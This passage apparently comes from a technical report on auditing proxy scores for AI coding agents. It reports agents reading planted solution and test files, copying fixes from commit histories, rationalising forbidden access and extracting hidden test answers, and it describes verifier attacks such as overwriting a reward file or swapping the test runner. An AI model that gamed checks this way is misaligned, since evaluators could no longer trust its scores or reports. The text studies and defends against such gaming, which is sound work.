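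After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, so the gap today is uncertain.

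These results mean that a V based on the tests would be zero for a lot of work that maintainers would send back. They aren't evidence of gaming, because the agents couldn't see the tests.

METR also checked for wrong rejections by showing the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a change that the maintainers would merge on only one of 27 problems. This is consistent with OpenAI's 59.4% because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, which makes faulty tests more common in the sample. METR's sample included failures by weaker models that had gotten the answer wrong.

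### Agents that use the openings

Some agents use existing solutions that a benchmark leaves accessible. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 comparison in which the agent had found the original programmer's fix online.

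Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured this behaviour by adding a folder with the reference solution and the official tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. They also added software that logged any access to those files. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions, and 2,183 of the 2,225 runs finished. The table gives the percentage of finished runs in which the agent accessed the added files.

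| Model | No warning | Warned of an unspecified vulnerability | Warned of an information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

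The overall rate was 16.4%, but it depends on the mix of instructions and agents. The rate was 36% without a warning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 44% of flagged runs. With a warning about an unspecified vulnerability, the average was 26%. Roth and colleagues regard this condition as the most realistic, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but can't name a flaw that nobody has found.

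Each agent attempted each task once per condition, so differences of a few points mean little. Even Gemini's rise from 47.7% to 59.8% after a warning could be due to chance. The agents also ran in different software, which may account for some of the differences between models.

An agent that copied the reference solution could finish every item without revising anything and pass every test. It would earn the maximum S of 0.50 and look the same on all three signals as an excellent honest run.

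Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking because the software detects only the use of openings they planted. The rates are a lower bound on access to forbidden material, but the log doesn't show whether that access raised the score. An agent might open the files while looking around and then solve the task itself. Under the vague warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, which fits idle exploration as well as a deliberate search for answers. Kezendirane's replay test, which undoes the suspect move, would be hard to apply here because reading a file can't be undone.

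The figures for runs without a warning are especially ambiguous, because a note in the folder described its contents but didn't forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the task without them. This disclosure is useful, but it wouldn't change a score computed from test results.

GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the scripts inside, reasoning that running a file wasn't the same as reading it. A general instruction not to cheat leaves the agent to decide what counts as cheating. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given such a warning, considered whether using the reference solution would be an exploit and decided that it was valid problem-solving.

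### Three scores for one model

When an evaluator detects cheating, the score depends on how they count those runs, as METR (2026) found in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some runs, it extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers.

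| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. To see how the estimates can differ so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and well within it under the third.

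Counting a cheated attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may underrate a capable model that took a shortcut. Discarding cheated attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which overrates a model that cheats mostly when it is stuck. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting cheated attempts as successes makes sense only if it doesn't matter how the agent got its result.

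All three rules count undetected cheating as success, so a model that hid its cheating better would get a longer time horizon. METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied some of the benchmark results and had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

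The standard rule is the safest for an evaluator who uses S. A developer who discards runs with detected cheating and averages the rest would reward an agent for getting caught cheating on tasks it was about to fail.

### Why these rates don't give an overall frequency

Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task's description, so an agent can pass only by ignoring the description. The models did so in 78% to 100% of tasks. In EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks with opportunities to cheat, they cheated in at most 2%. GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often of the four but cheated least often on ImpossibleBench. A model's rate of gaming therefore depends on the set of tasks.

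How often agents game scores in ordinary use depends on how many tasks have a weakness they can exploit and how often they exploit it. Roth and colleagues planted a weakness in every task. If one task in twenty had a similar weakness and agents exploited it 26% of the time, they would game 1.3% of all tasks. If one in a thousand had one, they would game 0.026%. Audits of scorers can't establish how many tasks have such a weakness, because one that an expert found by reading the code may be hard for an agent to reach.

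In AppWorld's archive of agent runs from 2024, 249 runs created a payment request. Of these, 29 repeated an identical request, and at least six of those left a duplicate in the database, so agents do make the mistake that Abrich planted. All 29 runs failed for one reason or another, and none of the 89 runs that passed had repeated a request. The archived runs didn't use the tasks with the loophole, so they can't show how often an agent would benefit from it.

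Striking single cases are even weaker evidence of how often such failures happen. The production loop that accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated became known because it had gone wrong, and nobody knows how many similar loops worked well.

Company records avoid this kind of selection if they cover every change that developers make, but they may not measure the right thing. Suppose that after a company adopts coding agents, its developers open twice as many pull requests, while the share merged and the share later reverted stay the same. The number of reverts per developer doubles, but each change is no more likely to be reverted.

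A flat revert rate would be mildly reassuring, but it can hide a decline in quality if changes get smaller. If one line in 5,000 contains a fault serious enough to cause a revert, about 2% of 100-line changes will be reverted. Splitting the same work into 50-line changes should lower the rate to about 1%. If it stays at 2%, each line has become twice as likely to contain such a fault. Developers can also fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, and some faults take months to appear. Reviewers with twice as many pull requests to read may also miss more faults.

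A flat revert rate is even weaker evidence about rework as S defines it. R counts the revisions an agent makes before it hands over its work, while a revert happens after the merge and is often someone else's decision. An agent that rewrote its code five times could have the same revert rate as one that never reread it. If R and the revert rate were available for the same changes, an evaluator could check whether agents with low R produce code that lasts or leave the rework to other people.

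## How to audit a proxy score

The benchmark audits tested scorers that other people had already built and published. An evaluator who is designing a score can run similar tests earlier, before anyone trains on it or uses it to choose between agents. The procedure has six steps:

1. Record who can change each signal and its denominator.
2. Build pairs of runs whose true order the evaluator knows, and check that the score ranks them correctly.
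3. Undo one suspected exploit at a time and recompute the score.
4. Vary the weights and the aggregation rule.
5. Apply optimisation pressure and measure how much.
6. Track agreement with a held-out reference, which is a better measure of the target that the agent can't see and nobody optimises against.

Researchers have tested these steps separately and on different kinds of task, but apparently nobody has tested the whole sequence. The example score is again S = 0.5P − 0.2R − 0.3V, where P is task progress, R is rework and V is the fraction of verifiers that reject.

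### Who can change each number

Each signal in S is a fraction, so an agent can move it through the top or the bottom.

| Quantity | How an agent could change it | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Items complete | Mark an item without doing it | Count only items a verifier has accepted |
| Items in total | Drop or split items | Fix the list before the run |
| Lines that revise earlier work | Write drafts outside the recorded files | Record every file the agent writes |
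| Lines in total | Add filler | Inspect a sample of runs for filler |
| Verifiers that reject | Mislead a verifier or edit its files | Run verifiers where the agent can't write |
| Verifiers counted | Add easy calls or crash a verifier | Fix the number before the run |

The total number of lines is easy to overlook. If the careful agent from the worked example writes 100 lines, another 100 lines of filler would halve R and raise S by 0.03.

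An agent's own report is a poor source for P. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine recent models chains of coding requests, each building on the code the agent had already written. The verifier failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning a shortcoming, compared with 65% of all steps.

The list should also include where the software stores the final score. While developing the benchmark, Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own verifiers, and one submission passed because it left behind a background process that overwrote the reward file.

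Jarmak separates two causes of a wrong verdict. The verifier may not have run properly on the intended work, or it may have judged the work poorly. An agent could get a draft accepted and then edit it, so that V describes an earlier version of the code. Storing the versions of the work, verifier and environment with each verdict lets auditors detect such edits.

### Pairs with a known order

Damaging a good run is an easy way to get two runs whose correct ranking is known. *RubricRobustness* does this to answers that an automatic grader has already scored, by reversing statements, deleting parts and adding irrelevant text. *Judge Reliability Harness* also makes edits that preserve the meaning and so shouldn't change the score.

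*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduces the Evaluator Stress Test, which uses controlled changes of this kind to detect gaming. The test is meant to separate gains due to content from gains due to a weakness in the evaluator, such as a preference for certain formatting or a bug in a physics simulator. If an answer no longer outscores the others once its formatting is removed, its lead probably came from the formatting.

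The table applies such changes to the careful run, which scores 0.34.

| Change to the careful run | New S | What S should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the comments | 0.34 | Stay the same |
| Put a vulnerability back | 0.24 | Fall a lot |
| Misname a variable | 0.24 | Fall slightly |
| Mark unfinished items complete | 0.44 | Not rise |
| Leave a bug that no verifier detects, and so avoid the rework | 0.40 | Fall |

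S passes the first two tests, but it gives a misnamed variable the same weight as a vulnerability. It also rises in the last two rows, where the work is the same or worse.

A run that does nothing is also worth scoring. In *Multi-step SWE*, the tests for each step include cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that leaves the code unchanged gets no credit. Under S, an idle agent has no progress and no rework, so it scores 0 if the original program passes all three verifiers. An agent that correctly completes a fifth of the items, with 60% rework and no rejections, scores −0.02 and ranks below the idle agent.

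Building many pairs helps the evaluator find which kinds of fault the score misses, though deliberate damage may not resemble the mistakes agents make.

### Undoing one suspected exploit

Pairs built in advance can't include exploits the evaluator hasn't thought of. When a real run looks suspicious, the evaluator can use Kezendirane's replay test, which reverses a suspect move and recomputes the score.

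Suppose an agent finishes 80% of the items but marks all of them complete, with no rework. The security verifier rejects its change, but the other two verifiers accept it. The evaluator counts every verifier call, and the agent adds nine calls that are bound to pass.

| Repair | S |
|---|---|
| None | 0.475 |
| Clear the false marks | 0.375 |
| Remove the nine extra calls | 0.400 |
| Both | 0.300 |

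The false marks added 0.10 and the extra calls added 0.075, which sum to the total inflation of 0.175 because S adds P and V. Two moves that affect the same fraction can hide each other's effects, as when an agent falsely marks an item complete and then drops it from the list.

A gate can also hide an exploit. If any security rejection sets S to −0.50, clearing the false marks leaves this run's score unchanged, and the evaluator might conclude that false marks do no harm. But they would affect the score again once the agent passed the security verifier. The evaluator should therefore repeat each repair with the gate off.

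### Changing the weights

An auditor can rescore stored runs under other weights without running the agents again. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that build prediction models from tables of data. Its software calculates a process reward from the agent's work, with weights of 0.55 on predictive performance, 0.15 on planning and 0.30 on the quality of the code and working methods. It subtracts limited penalties for minor faults and gives zero for critical errors such as training on the answers. It measures final quality separately, with one hidden test at the end of the run.

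One study rescored 3,360 stored runs under 15 sets of weights. Within each task, it correlated the reward an agent earned before its final submission with the final quality of its model. The reward was weak evidence of quality under every set of weights. The average correlation was 0.176 with the original weights, 0.239 when only performance counted and 0.050 when only code quality counted.

Rescoring stored runs can't show how an agent would respond to new weights, because those runs were produced under the old ones. Suppose an evaluator triples the weight on V from 0.3 to 0.9. The careful run still scores 0.34, while the hasty run with the vulnerability falls from 0.40 to 0.20, so the careful run now ranks higher. But an agent working under the new weights would gain three times as much from misleading a verifier, and if no agent tried this under the old weights, the stored runs contain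 no example of it. Similarly, admissible weights protect only against actions the evaluator has listed.

Tsymbalov and colleagues therefore also reran an agent under each set of weights, 120 times per set. Average final quality ranged from 0.496 to 0.550, compared with 0.521 under the original weights, and none of the differences from the original was clearly more than chance. A set's result on the stored runs did not predict the quality of its new runs, with a correlation across the 15 sets of only about 0.09 (calculated from the published averages).

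The new runs don't show that weights are unimportant. The agents weren't training on the reward and couldn't see the detailed checks behind it, so the weights had little chance to affect their behavior. The margins of error, about ±0.05, were also wide enough to hide a modest effect.

### Applying and measuring pressure

An instruction is the mildest form of pressure. When Tsymbalov and colleagues told agents to maximise the process reward, it rose by only 0.003 while final quality fell by 0.050. When they also told agents the names of the criteria, the reward rose by 0.014 and quality fell by 0.039. In both cases, an evaluator who looked only at the reward would have seen a slight improvement.

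A harsher prompt told agents to treat the reward as their only goal and deliberately not solve the task. It lowered the reward from 0.630 to 0.603 and quality from 0.747 to 0.664. The agents kept 89% of their normal quality, so they can't have followed the instruction very closely, and the result is weak evidence about an agent that really tries to earn the reward without doing the work.

Selection is easier to measure, because the evaluator can say exactly how many runs compete. One pool of stored runs is enough to estimate the effect at many levels. Rank N runs by S from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). If a developer draws n of them at random and keeps the best, the run ranked i wins with probability

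C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each run's reference score by this probability and adding the results gives the expected true quality of the winner. The evaluator can repeat this for larger and larger n and look for the point where S keeps rising but true quality starts to fall.

Suppose 2 of 200 runs used an exploit and got the two highest scores. In a random sample of 10 of these runs, the highest-scoring run used an exploit about 10% of the time, and in a sample of 100, about 75% of the time. An audit that only checked the best of 10 would underestimate the risk to a developer who later selects the best of 100.

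Training applies more pressure than either method and can produce exploits that appear in no stored run, so a score meant for training needs a trial training run. If an audit finds no gaming, the evaluator should also report how much influence the score had, for example with Lee and colleagues' pressure ratio.

### A reference that reads different evidence

All of these checks need some measure of true quality. Evaluators often justify a proxy score by showing that it agrees with another measure, but two measures can agree merely because both are based on the same text.

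*Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) gives an example of a score meant to find questions that one language model refused and another answered. The score measured how much the first 50 characters of the two models' responses differed. Weon and Kang validated it against a keyword rule that looked for typical refusal phrases in the same 50 characters. The score predicted the rule's results almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.985, where 0.5 is chance. Against refusal decisions based on the complete responses, its AUROC was only 0.592.

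The mismatch arose because each model had its own standard opening. In one pair, both models refused, but the first began by describing its thinking process and the second began with the refusal. The openings looked very different and only one contained a refusal phrase, so the score and the keyword rule both wrongly counted the pair as a disagreement.

Weon and Kang treat this case only as motivation, because the result depended on how they labelled refusals. Their better evidence comes from factual questions, where they kept the score, the validation rule and the judge the same and varied only how much text the score and the rule used. When both used 50 characters, the score's AUROC was 0.184 higher against the rule than against actual correctness. At 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045.

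To check whether shared text explains the agreement between a score and its validation rule, Weon and Kang apply the rule only to text that the score didn't read. If the agreement largely disappears, the shared text is a plausible explanation for it. The check can't prove this, because the beginning of a response also predicts what comes later. It also requires the complete outputs, and only three of the eleven outside validation setups they examined could support it.

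S could have the same problem if P came from a checklist in the agent's final report and the evaluator validated S by asking a language model to grade that report. Ticking an unfinished item would raise both S and the model's grade. A better reference would be a grade from an engineer who inspects the code and runs the program without seeing the report or S. Weon and Kang studied short scores computed from text, so applying their work to agents is an inference.

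### Tracking agreement over time

A score that agrees with its reference today can stop agreeing as agents change. Shihab, Akter and Sharma track the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward during training. In each window of 50 time steps, their software compares the correlation with the level learned early in training and raises an alarm if it has fallen by more than 0.5.

The full Evaluator Stress Test has a reported precision of 78.4% and recall of 81.7% in reinforcement learning, and a precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% for language models. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were gaming, and recall is the share of gaming cases that the test flagged.

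Three experts independently labelled 2,156 reinforcement learning training episodes. They agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Shihab, Akter and Sharma chose the alarm thresholds using the same labelled set, though they held out whole combinations of environment and algorithm for testing. Another 13,091 episodes had no expert labels, so they don't count towards precision and recall.

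These figures can't show how much the perturbations help, because the paper's first version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (July 2025), reports the same 78.4% and 81.7% for a set of six anomaly detectors without the perturbation test. The two most useful detectors in that version compare the proxy with the true reward. Removing either one lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about four points, compared with about one point at most for any other detector. An evaluator without a reference for the true reward couldn't use either of them.

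The detectors' precision also depends on how common gaming is. The experts found it in 21.3% of episodes, and the published figures imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of honest episodes. If only 2% of episodes involved gaming and the error rates stayed the same, about one in five flagged episodes would involve gaming.

Correlation by itself can mislead in two ways. If every run gains 0.10 from the same trick, the correlation between S and the reference doesn't change. If agents become more consistent, the correlation can fall without any gaming. Suppose S equals true quality plus noise, and the two have the same standard deviation, so the correlation is 0.71. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to a fifth, the correlation drops to about 0.20, which is low enough to set off the alarm.

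Auditors can track how often experts approve runs with a given score. If experts once approved 80% of runs that scored about 0.40 and now approve 60%, the score has become inflated, however well it correlates with their judgments. Half of the reviewed runs could be chosen at random and half from the highest-scoring runs, where successful gaming is most likely.

The evaluator should also compare runs of the same task. In GRACE-DS, the average reward for each way of organising the agent's work had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the runs that received a final score. The rank correlation between reward and quality averaged only about 0.30 within individual tasks, and it was slightly negative when all runs were pooled. Leaving out runs without a final score also hides failures. Among the seven main ways of organising the work, the one with the highest average reward had the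 lowest quality once missing results counted as zero.

### Repairing the verifiers

If an agent can gain by preventing a verifier from running, the evaluator can penalize missing verdicts. *Multi-step SWE* gives a step zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit. In the worked example, when the hasty agent's security scan timed out, the agent still scored 0.40 even with the missing verdict counted as a rejection. The equivalent of the *Multi-step SWE* rule would give it −0.50, so the agent could never gain by crashing a verifier.

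The rule works only if the agent can't change the declared number. The rule also can't detect false results. In another attack on *Multi-step SWE*'s verifiers, a submission replaced the test runner with one that reported every test as passing, and the count would still have been correct. If the evaluator's own systems failed in 2% of runs, the rule would also lower the careful agent's average score by about 0.017, unless the evaluator reran the verifier before applying it.

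Finding and fixing such weaknesses by hand is slow. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Their software first moves grading to a separate environment and copies only the agent's expected output files into it. A model then reads the verifier's code and tries to earn full reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second agent repairs the verifier or restricts which files are copied, and the attacks start again.

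One task asks for a bug fix in a Python library. Its first version copied the submission's whole project folder, so the submission's tests could replace the real ones. The revised version copied only the file that needed fixing and added tests that the agent couldn't change.

The software keeps a repair only if known good solutions still pass, a new agent can solve the task without hints, and a review finds that the repair hasn't weakened the verifier or changed the task.

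Zeng, Zhong and colleagues used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to harden 102 command-line tasks, then had stronger models attack them. The results for Claude Opus 5 show what each part contributed.

| State of the verifiers | Ordinary attempts that passed | Successful attacks, no hints | Successful attacks, verifier code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
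| One repair, unchecked | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| One repair, checked | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated attack and repair, checked | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Hardening also worked against the other two attackers. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 82.4% to 49.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 83.3% to 40.2% when they could read the verifier's code. Both rates were still high after hardening, so evaluators have good reason to hide even a hardened verifier's code from agents.

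Unchecked repairs blocked more attacks than a single checked repair, but they lowered the pass rate for ordinary attempts by 11.4 points compared with separate grading alone. Some of the added rejections may have been correct, because the pass rate depends only on the verifier's reward and the earlier verifier may have accepted faulty work. If all the added rejections were mistakes, they would lower the careful run's average S by about 0.01 under the mean and about 0.10 under a gate.

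The full procedure lost only 1.9 points compared with the original verifiers. That may underestimate the loss elsewhere, because all 102 tasks had a known good solution and GPT-5.6 Luna could solve them all. A correct solution unlike any in the stored set could still fail. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged which attacks, including its own, were successful, and any successful attacks it missed would make the verifiers look safer than they are.

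### Untried exploits and worn-out references

An audit covers only the exploits that somebody tried, and a few failed attempts are weak evidence that even those don't work. Claude Opus 5, attacking without hints, could initially exploit 295 tasks across the three collections that Zeng, Zhong and colleagues hardened. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. But an attack that works 20% of the time fails three times in a row about half the time. After three independent failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still 63%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures without a success.

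The results also apply only to the agents in the audit. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 weren't among the three attackers and might find exploits that the older ones missed. A new tool or a change in the weights can also create opportunities to game the score, so each is a reason to repeat the relevant steps.

A held-out reference also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest reference score. If each score has a standard error of 0.03, the winner will appear about 0.056 better than it is, by chance. If the developer keeps revising the agent in response to the reference, the reference becomes another proxy score. Mittal and Gupta's attacker exploited an audit set even though it saw only the scores.

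To slow this down, the evaluator can keep one reference for routine monitoring and another for rare decisions such as a release. For S, engineers might review a sample of runs every month, while a second group reviews different tasks only before a release. The developers should not see the second group's individual verdicts, because each verdict they use to improve the agent makes the next review less independent.
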